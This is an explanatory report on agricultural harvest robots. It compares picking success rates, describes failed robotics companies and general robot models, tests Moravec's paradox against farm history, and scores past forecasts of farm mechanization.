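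When people lined the gripper up by hand, it picked 32 berries a minute, and 90 percent of them were ripe. A human picker picked 55 a minute, and 98 percent were ripe. When the robot worked by itself on a research farm in Georgia, it gripped 23 of 25 clusters. But it could try only the clusters it could see, and in a separate survey, leaves and stems hid about 60 percent of clusters from the main camera. The robot's berries were also 15 to 21 percent softer than hand-picked ones, partly because the team tested them about five hours after picking.

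The success rates in these trials measure different things:

| Trial | Success rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries, Beijing greenhouse | 89% | A completed pick |
| Strawberries, open fields in Germany | 71% | An attempt that picks a berry |
| Apples, Washington orchards | 80% | An attempt on an apple within reach |
| Tomatoes, Osaka university study | 81% | A tomato picked, from the front or the side |
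| Tomatoes, commercial greenhouse in Japan | 45% | A targeted tomato harvested |
| Blueberries, Georgia research farm | 92% | A cluster gripped, however many berries come off |

Robots also tend to do worse as conditions become more realistic. A pepper-picking robot in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) succeeded 92.3 percent of the time in simulation but in only 30 of 47 tries (64 percent) on real peppers, which hung on artificial plants indoors.

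### The robots farms already use

Milking robots have been on sale since the early 1990s, when Dutch dairy farms began using them. A cow walks into a stall to eat, a sensor identifies her, and an arm guided by lasers or cameras attaches the milking cups. Farms in the Netherlands and Scandinavia have adopted them widely. American dairies have bought far fewer, probably because they have larger herds and can hire cheaper workers.

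Milking is easier to automate than fruit picking. The cow comes to the machine and stands in a known position, and a pipe carries the milk away, so the arm never has to handle the product. Cows also need milking two or three times a day all year, so a milking robot does not have to earn back its cost in a short harvest season.

Camera-guided sprayers, such as John Deere's See & Spray, detect weeds while driving over the field and open only the nozzles above them. Laser weeders detect weeds in the same way and burn them. Mistakes matter less in weeding than in picking fruit. A weed that survives costs the grower little, and the machine can return for it a week later, but a robot that squeezes a strawberry too hard ruins fruit the grower wanted to sell.

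Robots can also treat plants without touching them. Saga Robotics' Thorvald robots shine ultraviolet light on strawberry plants to control disease. In 2025 they worked across a fifth of Britain's tabletop strawberry production, according to Fruitnet. Saga had more than 150 robots in Britain and California. They ran 97 percent of the time and drove over 200,000 kilometers without a driver. Thorvald has to follow the same rows as a strawberry picker, but it doesn't have to find the berries.

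Driverless tractors build on the satellite steering that many grain farms already use with a driver in the cab. In 2022, John Deere introduced one for working the soil. An open field has few obstacles, and a tractor can stop and wait for instructions if it detects something unexpected. The technology has not guaranteed commercial success. Monarch Tractor, which makes an electric tractor that can drive itself, was "in trouble" by late 2025, according to AgFunder.

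### Companies that closed or sold

Abundant Robotics, founded in 2016, built a robot that picked apples by suction. The company said the robot could reach 50 to 90 percent of the fruit on a tree and pick an apple every two seconds (Fruit Growers News, 2021). It ran small commercial trials in the United States and with T&G Global, a large New Zealand grower. The company shut down in July 2021. According to its liquidation memo, it had been "unable to develop the market traction necessary" to support the business (Crowe, 2021, *Abundant Robotics shuts down fruit harvesting business*).

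Another apple-harvester company, advanced.farm, closed in early 2025. Its founder, Kyle Cobb, said it had run out of funding and needed another $5 million to $10 million over two seasons to reach a commercial product, according to Good Fruit Grower's *Citing funding shortfall advanced farm shuts down work on apple harvester*. Venture capital had become scarce, and growers could not make up the difference because the apple industry was in a downturn, caused partly by the same labor costs that made them want a robot. Growers on Washington's tree fruit research commission thought the machine was close to ready, but they were not neutral because the commission had helped pay for it.

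The equipment maker CNH Industrial later bought the company's assets, according to Western Growers' *A strong year of steady innovation meets harsh realities*, so the technology may return under a tractor brand, from a company that can fund it for longer.

Tortuga's strawberry robots came close to human speed in a California field in 2022. The company is now part of Oishii, which AgFunderNews lists among the companies that focus on tabletop and greenhouse strawberries, so the robots seem to have moved to a setting that suits them better. Tevel, an Israeli company still in the business, makes flying robots that pick fruit. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Tevel Aerobotics Technologies Ltd*, it has 70 employees and has earned its first revenues.

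Weeding robots have failed commercially too. FarmWise, also founded in 2016, raised $65 million. It first built a self-propelled weeding robot, then switched to a weeding and cultivating machine called the Vulcan. AgFunderNews' *FarmWise AI-powered weeding tech 'commercially ready' despite company restructuring and wind down* reports that FarmWise's sales were growing too slowly for it to become profitable before its money ran out. Taylor Farms, a salad company that had invested in FarmWise, bought its assets.

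The people who ran or funded these companies say the companies failed for lack of money or customers. They have reason to blame the market rather than the robots, but the two explanations overlap, because a robot that picked as cheaply as a crew would have found customers more easily, even in a bad year.

### Do general robot models help?

Most picking robots run software that engineers wrote and tuned for one crop. A general pretrained robot model could reduce that work. Developers train such a model on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, then adapt it to a new job with a small number of examples. The most common kind, a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs commands that move the arm.

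Zhao and colleagues adapted three of these models to pick greenhouse strawberries. An operator wearing a virtual reality headset guided the robot through 3.7 hours of picking, and the team trained each model on the recordings. The best was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Measure | Adapted general model (π0.5) | Conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Pick success | 74% | 89% |
| Seconds per pick | 32.6 | 8.3 |
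| Damage score | 4.1% | 3.8% |

The general model usually found the berry but often failed to enclose and detach it. Without the camera beside the gripper, its success rate fell from 74 to 42 percent. The model recovered from mistakes better than the conventional system. When a berry slipped, the model usually tried again, while the conventional system often moved to put down a berry it did not have. The model was also much cheaper to develop, because one person could adapt it fairly quickly, while the conventional system required a team of specialists and a long development cycle.

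*HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) reported a similar result with artificial fruit. A general model called SmolVLA reached the chosen fruit in 84 percent of attempts but never picked it. Software designed for the task, which marked the exact point where the gripper should close, picked 88 percent.

Neither study trained a model on one crop and tested it on another, so they don't show whether general models improve transfer between crops. But Zhao and colleagues showed that a model trained on other tasks could learn strawberry picking on an unfamiliar robot from less than four hours of examples.

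General models have helped farm robots more with seeing than with handling. The Michigan State apple robot uses general image models to find fruit, then moves its arms with conventional software. Carbon Robotics, which makes laser weeders, has replaced its separate models for each crop with one trained on 150 million labeled plants. The company says farmers can now start weeding any crop within minutes (Oitzman, *Carbon Robotics partners with iMerit to power instant in-field AI customization*, 2026). Bonsai Robotics' *From Pixels to Fields, Foundation Models are Rewriting Agriculture* (2026) describes one model that works in orchards, vineyards, bedded crops and greenhouses.

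The picking results may soon be out of date. In November 2026, researchers at the technology company Apple had general-purpose AI models control robot arms directly, without training them for the tasks (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026). The models succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks. They failed a twentieth as often as a strong vision-language-action model, the kind of model that Zhao and colleagues had tested on strawberries eight months earlier. But the trials took place off the farm, so they did not test whether the same approach can find a ripe berry under wet leaves and pick it without bruising it.

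## Does farm history bear out Moravec's paradox?

Farm history supports a narrow version of Moravec's paradox, the idea that what people find easy is hard for machines. Almost any adult can learn to pick strawberries, and robots still do it slowly and badly. But threshing grain, digging potatoes and stripping cotton are also easy for people, and machines took over those jobs long ago without copying how people did them.

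### Why Moravec expected reasoning to be easier

Moravec based his argument on evolution. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". People see, walk and grasp so well that they don't notice how much computation it takes. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. It feels hard because the brain is poorly organized for it, though it may need little computation. Computers did not evolve this way, so programmers should find reasoning easier to reproduce than perception and movement.

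Laboratory experience was similar. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers already running reasoning programs. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 a computer could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that moved ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

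Moravec also tried to measure the gap between computers and the brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes more than a billion instructions a second. He scaled this up to about 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. By that estimate, the personal computers of 1999 were roughly a million times too slow.

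On this view the paradox was temporary, because faster computers would eventually close the gap. Moravec thought the first broadly competent robots might arrive by 2010, and *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power in the 2020s. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) puts the brain's raw processing power close to that of a single H100, a chip for training and running AI. Developers could connect a strawberry robot to one, so a lack of computing power no longer explains why robots pick so slowly.

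### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought evolutionary age was an incomplete explanation. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He argued that evolution greatly improves a skill only if the skill is old and being better at it helps an animal survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions.

The genome is too small to encode these skills directly. Storing the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, around 250,000 times what the genome can hold. Erdil concluded that evolution must have improved how the brain learns. The brain learns from far less data than AI systems do, so he expected AI to catch up first on skills that evolution had barely improved and that had plenty of training data.

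He also proposed spotting those skills by how little people with the same training differ in them, since evolution should have left little variation in the skills it optimized most. A top mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another's. In December 2024 he therefore expected AI to take over mathematics, software engineering and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

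Strawberry picking fits this rule fairly well. The fastest pickers are about two and a half times as quick as a typical California worker, well short of tenfold. The rule would presumably have given the same answer for canning tomatoes, but machines were picking those by the late 1960s. A reader of Erdil's essay also objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players move far better than most people ever could. Another replied that these are not the everyday movements that evolution worked on. The rule therefore depends on deciding in advance which movements count.

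*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses Erdil's ideas to score 19,000 tasks from a US government database of jobs. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The agriculture score is weaker evidence about farming than it seems, because the database describes jobs as they are today. Threshing and cotton picking no longer take up much of a farm worker's day, so its farm tasks are mainly those that earlier machines did not take over.

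### Did anybody test it?

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had tested the paradox. He wrote that a proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the ratings against each other. In his view, people who repeat the paradox consider only the tasks that AI researchers find interesting.

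Many tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them without fuss. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, and few serious researchers work on them. The remaining tasks are either easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, or the reverse, such as searching the web. Anybody who looks only at these last two groups will conclude that tasks easy for people are hard for AI, and vice versa.

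*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, an earlier forum post, made much the same argument and attributed the paradox to people remembering the surprising cases. It distinguished Moravec's original claim, about how much computation perception needs, from the popular claim that human and machine strengths are opposites. It concluded that how hard a task is for people tells us very little, either way, about how hard it is for machines.

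Narayanan also pointed to computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, sharply improved AI's ability to recognize objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind it dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children*. On farms, better vision has mainly helped machines that don't have to handle the crop, such as sprayers and laser weeders.

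Several studies have since compared human and machine difficulty more carefully. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) tested people and three AI models on 100 puzzles of five types, measuring difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within each type, the puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models, with correlations of −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

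*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that office-style computer tasks that were harder for people also tended to be harder for AI agents. The agents struggled with 76 percent of the tasks that were hard for people, 57 percent of the medium ones and 44 percent of the easy ones. The easy tasks they struggled with often involved perception, such as closing a pop-up window that moved around the screen.

The puzzle result suggests that both sides of the argument can be right. Among similar tasks, those that are harder for people tend to be harder for machines, but the order can reverse between different kinds of task. Fruit picking shows the first pattern, because leaves that hide a berry slow down both people and robots. But none of these studies tested physical work.

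### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Narayanan thought the paradox was wrong about reasoning as well. Early reasoning programs worked only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. He wrote that building AI that could replace human experts in open-ended fields "like law or scientific research" was still "very much unsolved".

Within the year, AI was producing major mathematical research. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution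 of prime numbers.

That proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Forecasters with strong track records had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Millennium problems are a small group of prize questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge still played a large part. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes him steering the search from a simpler setting, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

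Narayanan's claim about scientific research therefore did not hold up for mathematics. The proofs don't affect his point about law, and Williams notes that the same ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. But one of Narayanan's explanations for the limits of AI reasoning has held up better. He suggested that AI can't practice legal reasoning the way it practices chess, because no program can immediately tell a good legal argument from a bad one. In mathematics, by contrast, Lean can check a finished proof automatically.

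Erdil's 2024 forecast did well here, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could match a strawberry crew in an open field. But fast feedback in mathematics could explain that order without evolution. A picking robot gets feedback slowly, because a bruise may take hours or weeks to show and the fruit is in season for only part of the year.

### Sorting farm tasks by difficulty

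Narayanan's test needs tasks from all four groups, and farming provides them. In the table below, a task is easy for people if an ordinary adult can do it acceptably after a little practice, however tiring it is. A task is early for machines if they did most of it on commercial farms by 1988, when *Mind Children* came out.

| | Early for machines | Late for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Threshing grain, digging potatoes, stripping cotton, sorting loose tomatoes by color | Picking strawberries, picking fresh apples, cutting iceberg lettuce |
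| Hard for people | Adding up thousands of figures in a farm's accounts | Breeding a tomato that ripens all at once |

Harvesting strawberries, apples and lettuce fits the paradox because it is easy for people and hard for machines. Arithmetic also fits, since it is hard for people and easy for machines. Moravec's example was William Shanks, who spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong. But farm tasks that were easy for people and mechanized early do not fit the paradox.

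Each of those machines avoided the part of the job that needs human eyes and fingers, which is finding individual grains, potatoes or bolls. A threshing machine beats the grain out of whole sheaves with a spinning drum. A potato digger lifts the entire row and sifts out the soil, and a cotton stripper pulls everything off the plant.

Sorting tomatoes is a closer test of the paradox because it is perceptual work. Electronic sorters had taken over most of it in California by 1981, seven years before Moravec published *Mind Children*. He estimated that the retina makes ten million detections a second, but a sorter only had to measure the color of loose fruit moving past a sensor.

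Moravec's claim was about perception and control, so "easy" here doesn't mean "not tiring". If it did, threshing would count as hard, and farm history would fit the popular paradox much better, since machines took over a lot of exhausting work first. But that would only show that machines are stronger than people, which has been known since the steam engine.

The table is also open to Narayanan's complaint, because its examples are hand-picked. The nine crops that the University of California's early mechanization program began with are a less selective sample. An ordinary adult could learn to harvest any of them by hand, and machines now do most of the harvest for six. The program's engineers probably chose crops that looked promising, so the success rate for crops in general may be lower. A forecaster who relied on the popular paradox would still have expected failure with all nine.

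### What Moravec actually claimed

These cases support the narrower claim that copying the human method is hard, while a redesigned task may be easy. Redesign does not always work, as Florida's orange growers found with shakers, but devices there that imitated hand picking did worse.

People in the industry have drawn different lessons from the paradox. *Moravec's Paradox for Ag Robotics* quotes a 2021 Western Growers report that attributed slow progress in harvest automation mainly to the difficulty of "replicating the human hand". UC ANR's *Moravec's Paradox*, written for berry growers, recommends using machines' strengths instead of trying to give them human abilities, and the example of the canning tomato supports that advice.

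Moravec's defenders could reply that he never claimed anything more. His 1988 comparison was with the skills of a one-year-old, and in 1991 he wrote about making a machine see and act "in the raw physical world". He knew that machines did well in places people had prepared for them. In 2000 he described factory carts that followed wires buried under the floor, and robots that worked without fault for years, but only on prearranged routes.

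The reply is fair, so farm history does not refute Moravec, but the reply also makes his claim much less useful for forecasting. Somebody who applied the claim to tomatoes in 1950 would have been right that no machine could soon pick like a hand crew, but could easily have missed that a machine would replace the crew within twenty years. A forecast of when machines will take over a job also has to consider whether people can change the job.

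### Robots outside farming

The same pattern appears in robots that work elsewhere. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, rates how well autonomous robots could do fourteen tasks in February 2026, based on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, surveying under water |
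| Pilot projects | Delivering food, transporting a person through a large building |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

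Navigation is the most advanced area because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because the owner can design the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage, works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item.

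Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transferring skills to new tasks and places. Most demonstrations show robots trained on one task in one place. Laundry and tidying are partial exceptions. Robots from Physical Intelligence, which made the model that researchers adapted to pick strawberries, have done both in homes they had not been trained in.

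Progress since February has been quick but uneven. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen challenges, including peeling an orange and opening doors, most of which an eight-year-old could do. Physical Intelligence's robots managed ten of them within three and a half months. Holson told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. But the robots succeeded 52 percent of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). By late summer, the newsletter had found nobody who had solved any of the harder challenges Holson set in January.

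Companies are also reporting faster learning. In August the startup Generalist said its latest model could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar announcement for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. If those results hold up outside the companies' own tests, transfer will be a smaller obstacle than it was in February. Household tasks remain difficult for now. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its failure rate from Stanford's latest AI Index, a yearly report on the field.

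General reasoning models might supply some of the missing flexibility, but the evidence conflicts. Anthropic found that the models it tested handled objects far better through a vision-language-action model than by controlling the arm themselves. In November, however, Apple's researchers found that the general models they tested did very well without one. The tests used different tasks, so it is too early to say that better reasoning will solve the handling problem.

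These robots also raise a problem for the evolutionary explanation. At a 2026 competition in Beijing, a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has. Animals were moving around for hundreds of millions of years before primates evolved grasping hands. If evolutionary age made a skill hard to automate, robots should have learned to handle objects before they learned to run. One startup's chief executive told Understanding AI that dancing is relatively easy because "the floor doesn't do anything". A strawberry plant moves when the robot touches it, and the berry can bruise.

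### Does control predict difficulty better?

Rivière and Denain's fourteen tasks show little relation between how easy a task is for people and how far robots had progressed on it. By a rough count, an ordinary adult could do eleven of the tasks without training. The other three are underwater surveying, which would otherwise need divers, and assembling computers and assembling furniture, which most people would need instructions for. Robots had reached pilot projects or commercial use in three of the eleven easy tasks and one of the other three, which is about the same proportion.

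A task's setting is a better predictor. Robots had reached that stage in four of the eight non-household tasks but in none of the six household ones. Fourteen tasks are too few to prove much, and "household" is only a stand-in for places that the robot's owner can't easily control. Control also can't be the whole explanation. Nobody controls the sea, but small steering errors matter little there, while fitting a key into a lock is difficult even on a laboratory bench.

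A strawberry-picking robot succeeded more often at raised tables in a Beijing greenhouse than a German one did in open fields. Different teams built the two robots, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

Forecasters who use control as a guide have to define it before looking at the results, because any task that robots do well can seem controlled afterward. They can ask, for example, whether the owner can set where the objects are, how many kinds of object the robot will meet, how large an error it can make without causing damage, and whether somebody can cheaply clean up its mistakes. Conditions in canning tomato fields suited the machine because breeders and growers had spent years making them so. A strawberry grower can improve some of these conditions by moving the plants onto tables, but few families would rebuild a kitchen for a robot.

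## How good were past forecasts of farm machines?

Forecasts of farm machines have usually been too optimistic, especially for crops that had no working machine at the time. People did better at predicting the spread of machines that growers were already buying, and did well when they predicted that growers would keep picking fresh produce by hand.

A forecast is easy to score if it has a deadline and a clear test of success. Many of the forecasts below have only one of these.

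### The end of hand picking by 1980

After the Bracero program ended, the US Department of Labor commissioned a three-volume study of harvest machinery. The researchers concluded that most of the machines under development would succeed and that within a decade growers would no longer need seasonal workers, according to the Center for Immigration Studies (2024). They urged the government to start training farm workers for other jobs.

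Growers were still hiring seasonal workers when the decade ended around 1980. Between 1960 and 1976, the hours of harvest labor per acre of fruit and vegetables fell by only 20 percent on average, according to a paper that three agricultural engineers, Sarig, Thompson and Brown, wrote for the Center for Immigration Studies in 2000. They estimated that at least a fifth of the country's vegetable acreage and two-fifths of its fruit acreage still depended entirely on hand harvesting.

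The Labor Department's researchers seem to have expected the labor shortage and the research effort to last, but neither did. *Tree fruit growers still looking for a mechanical harvester* (Fruit Growers News, 2011) describes the decline in this work at the US Department of Agriculture's research service. In 1970, Donald Peterson was one of ten engineers there working on fruit harvesting. Within a dozen years of the government's decision to stop funding such research, the service had closed every project but his.

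Sims made a more modest forecast in *Introduction to the Symposium*, a 1969 summary of a meeting on fruit and vegetable machinery, writing that growers would probably mechanize several more crops within five years. This is harder to score because Sims didn't name the crops. Machines harvested more than 80 percent of tart cherries and prunes by the early 1970s, but growers were already switching both crops to machines when Sims wrote. The forecast could count as a success or a failure, depending on how strictly it is scored.

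### Machines that were almost ready

*Mechanical Harvesting and Packing of Iceberg Lettuce* (Johnson and Zahara, January 1977) called a machine that could select, cut and trim lettuce the "immediate prospect" for the industry, but growers still cut most iceberg by hand. Johnson and Zahara may have meant only that cutting would be the first step to mechanize. They also found that the usual hand-cut system cost only slightly more than machine cutting, which left growers little reason to switch. Expectations were high enough that *Manufacturing Green Gold* (Friedland, Barton and Thomas, 1981), a book on the lettuce industry, included a chapter on what new harvesting technology would do to it.

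In June 2010 the economist Wallace Huffman wrote that engineers had made surprising progress on harvesters for fresh sweet cherries, apples and berries. He expected companies to be selling them within a few years, according to *The Status of Labor-Saving Mechanization in Fruits and Vegetables*. By 2012 he had left fresh apples off the list of machines in the final stages of testing. He still favored some berry machines, including the Black Ice Harvester, which used jets of air to knock ripe fruit loose without touching the bush.

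The berry forecast was partly right, because more growers now pick blueberries for the fresh market by machine. In December 2011 Matt Whiting, a fruit physiologist at Washington State University, also hoped to have a sweet cherry harvester on sale within a few years. Hand crews still pick sweet cherries and apples for the fresh market.

Apple machines had even more specific launch dates. Phil Brown, who owned a welding business, had developed a vacuum system that carried apples to the bin, so pickers no longer needed ladders or bags. In November 2011 he planned to start selling it the next year for $75,000 to $100,000, and he compared its likely impact to that of cold storage (Sigler, *Apple harvester represents a landmark change in technology*, 2011). In 2013 he and his partners still hoped to start selling it the following year, after at least one more major redesign (Fruit Growers News,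 *Apple grower tests harvester in real-world conditions*, 2013).

A rival, Picker Technologies, hoped to bring its own apple harvester to market "soon", according to Good Fruit Grower. That forecast can't be scored because it gives no date. Both companies were building machines to help pickers. Good Fruit Grower (2011) describes pickers placing apples by hand into Picker Technologies' air tubes, so the machine would not have replaced them even if it had launched promptly.

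Abundant Robotics wanted to replace pickers. In 2016 its chief executive told Good Fruit Grower that the company aimed to have its first apple-picking machines in commercial use in 2018. It reached only small commercial trials before closing in 2021.

### Machines already in use

The most accurate forecast came from Jack Deets, an executive at a company that made electronic tomato sorters. In the late 1970s he said every harvester in California would have one within four or five years, according to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*. He was predicting the spread of a machine that growers were already buying, and by 1981 the sorters handled virtually all of the state's canning tomatoes.

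In 2010 Calvin and Martin predicted for USDA ERS how growers of different crops would respond if labor costs rose significantly. Farm wages did rise. The forecasts for three of the following four crops were roughly right:

- They expected more raisin growers to use machines. The machines' share did rise, though probably from a lower level than they thought.
- They expected machines to take over the rest of the baby lettuce harvest. In 2022 Calvin and colleagues still listed it among the easiest crops to mechanize.
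- They expected asparagus growers to lose sales to imports unless somebody found a way to mechanize. Nobody did, and imports took almost the whole market.
- They expected more growers of processing oranges to turn to machines. Florida's growers instead stopped using them.

In their 2010 report, Calvin and Martin expected lettuce and strawberry growers to adopt mechanical aids, or harvesters if anyone could develop them. Growers have bought aids, but they have also hired many more guest workers, which was not one of the three main responses the report described.

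Engineers were also too optimistic about harvesting Florida's oranges by machine. Sarig, Thompson and Brown knew that earlier predictions of steady mechanization had failed, but still wrote that new machines could cut the cost of harvesting Florida citrus by 25 to 75 percent over the next ten years. Huffman reports that machine harvesting peaked at about 7 percent of the state's orange acreage in 2008–09, so most growers never saw those savings. Sarig, Thompson and Brown were right, however, that machines would not harvest most fresh fruit soon.

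In *Labor's Dwindling Harvest*, Barnett, Bertolucci and colleagues (1978) forecast job losses in 13 California crops for which growers were already using some kind of harvest machine. They projected that machines would eliminate at least 38,126 peak-season jobs by 1982 and at most 128,176 by 1987, with each job lasting about six weeks. The electronic tomato sorter eliminated perhaps a third as many jobs as the lower figure. Harvest mechanization stalled after 1980, so the other crops probably did not lose enough jobs to make up the rest, but changes in acreage make the lost jobs hard to count.

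### Forecasts that were too slow

Some forecasters underestimated machines. In the early 1960s, witnesses told Congress that ketchup would become a luxury without Braceros, according to the Center for Immigration Studies. Growers of canning tomatoes switched to machines instead, and California's output grew. Growers who had dismissed the harvester as futuristic in the 1950s also underestimated it.

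Forecasts of slow change were more accurate for fresh produce. In *Wages, Mechanization, and Employment in Harvesting Florida Tomatoes*, Zepp (1973) compared the cost of picking fresh tomatoes by hand with the cost of using a harvester adapted from the canning industry.

| Minimum wage per hour | Hand picking, per ton | Machine, per ton |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $28.00 | $32.57 |
| $1.60 | $31.70 | $32.17 |
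| $2.20 | $39.09 | $31.39 |

Zepp, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, predicted that machines would harvest at most 10 percent of Florida's fresh tomatoes within four to six years. Congress was considering raising the farm minimum wage from $1.30 to $2.20 over about three years, which would have made machine harvesting about 20 percent cheaper than hand picking. Zepp also knew that California's growers of canning tomatoes had switched to machines in three years. He expected Florida to move more slowly because workers were still available and the first buyers would carry the most risk. Growers still pick most fresh field tomatoes by hand, so his limit almost certainly held.

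Marketplace's *Harvesting tech shows up down on the farm as Brexit labor* (February 2020) reported that a robot could pick 25,000 raspberries in a 20-hour day, against 15,000 for a person working eight hours. That is one berry every 2.9 seconds, three times as fast as the strawberry robot in the Beijing greenhouse six years later. The report did not name the raspberry robot's maker or cite a test. A fruit grower it interviewed expected picking robots to take at least another decade to become widespread in Britain or Europe. With just over three years left, the grower looks likely to be right.

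### Two targets for the next five years

In April 2021 the produce trade association Western Growers set a goal of automating half of the harvest within ten years (Western Growers, 2021). Its 2025 report, *Our Next Move in Automation*, said that effectively zero percent of harvest work had been automated, along with 2 to 3 percent of other field work such as weeding, thinning and planting. The report described the original goal more broadly, as automating half of all labor on fruit and vegetable farms.

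The broader goal is easier, but progress toward it is also slow. Harvesting takes about two-thirds of the 850 million hours of farm labor that California growers hire, so automating 2 to 3 percent of non-harvest work covers about 1 percent of all hours. The association now expects to automate 15 to 20 percent of non-harvest work in five to seven years. Without progress on harvesting, that would be 5 to 7 percent of all hours around the 2031 deadline, little more than a tenth of the goal.

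Canning tomato growers moved more than half their harvest to machines in four years, but they could already buy a harvester when they started. Western Growers says that nobody has yet brought an automated fruit or vegetable harvester to commercial scale, and estimates that many startups need $50 million to $100 million and at least five to seven years to do so. In 2026, 49 years after Johnson and Zahara's report, it planned to ask for proposals for a grower-funded iceberg lettuce harvester.

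In 2022 John Deere planned to make its whole corn and soybean production system autonomous by 2030, including tillage, planting, spraying and harvesting, according to Precision Farming Dealer. Its finance chief told investors, "We're committing to have a total autonomy and automation solution" for both crops in the United States, according to Agri Marketing's *Deere Tells Investors It Expects Total Autonomy for Corn and Soybean Crops*.

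By November 2025, about 100 farms were using Deere's driverless tractors for tillage, according to *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (Reichenberger, 2025). Deere's technology chief expected a general release in "low single-digit years". People still had to drive the tractors between fields. Farmers had learned to plan routes around the wind, because the tractors stopped when debris blew in front of their cameras.

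Deere's latest goals for 2030 set numbers for sales growth, profit margins, acres logged in its software and people using it. John Deere's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2026) mentions autonomy only as an aspiration, without a date. Deere could still meet the target it set in 2022 by offering every machine in time, even if few farms had bought them. But it would have to release autonomous planting, spraying and harvesting within about four years, and even autonomous tillage is still in limited release more than four years after its launch.

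### Economists, engineers and sellers

| Made | Forecast or target | Who | Deadline | Machine at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Several more crops mechanized | Sims, university researcher | 1974 | In use for some crops | Unclear |
| About 1970 | No need for seasonal farm workers | Labor Department study | About 1980 | In use for some crops | Missed |
| 1973 | Machines pick at most 10% of Florida's fresh tomatoes | Zepp, economist | 1977–79 | Pilot tests | Almost certainly right |
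| Late 1970s | Electronic sorters on all California tomato harvesters | Deets, seller | Four or five years | In use | Right |
| 1978 | At least 38,126 California harvest jobs lost | Barnett and colleagues, farm labor researchers | 1982 | In use | Unclear, probably too high |
| 2000 | Florida citrus 25–75% cheaper to harvest | Sarig, Thompson and Brown, engineers | 2010 | In use | Missed |
| 2010 | Fresh cherry, apple and berry harvesters on sale | Huffman, economist | A few years | Prototypes | Mostly missed |
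| 2010 | Responses to higher wages in four crops | Calvin and Martin, economists | None | In use, except for asparagus | Three of four right |
| 2011 | Vacuum apple harvester on sale | Brown, seller | 2012 | Prototype | Missed |
| 2016 | Apple-picking robot in commercial use | Abundant Robotics, seller | 2018 | Prototype | Missed, apart from small trials |
| 2021 | Half of the harvest automated | Western Growers, trade association | 2031 | Prototypes | Far behind |
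| 2022 | Corn and soybean farming fully autonomous | John Deere, seller | 2030 | Tillage only | Behind |

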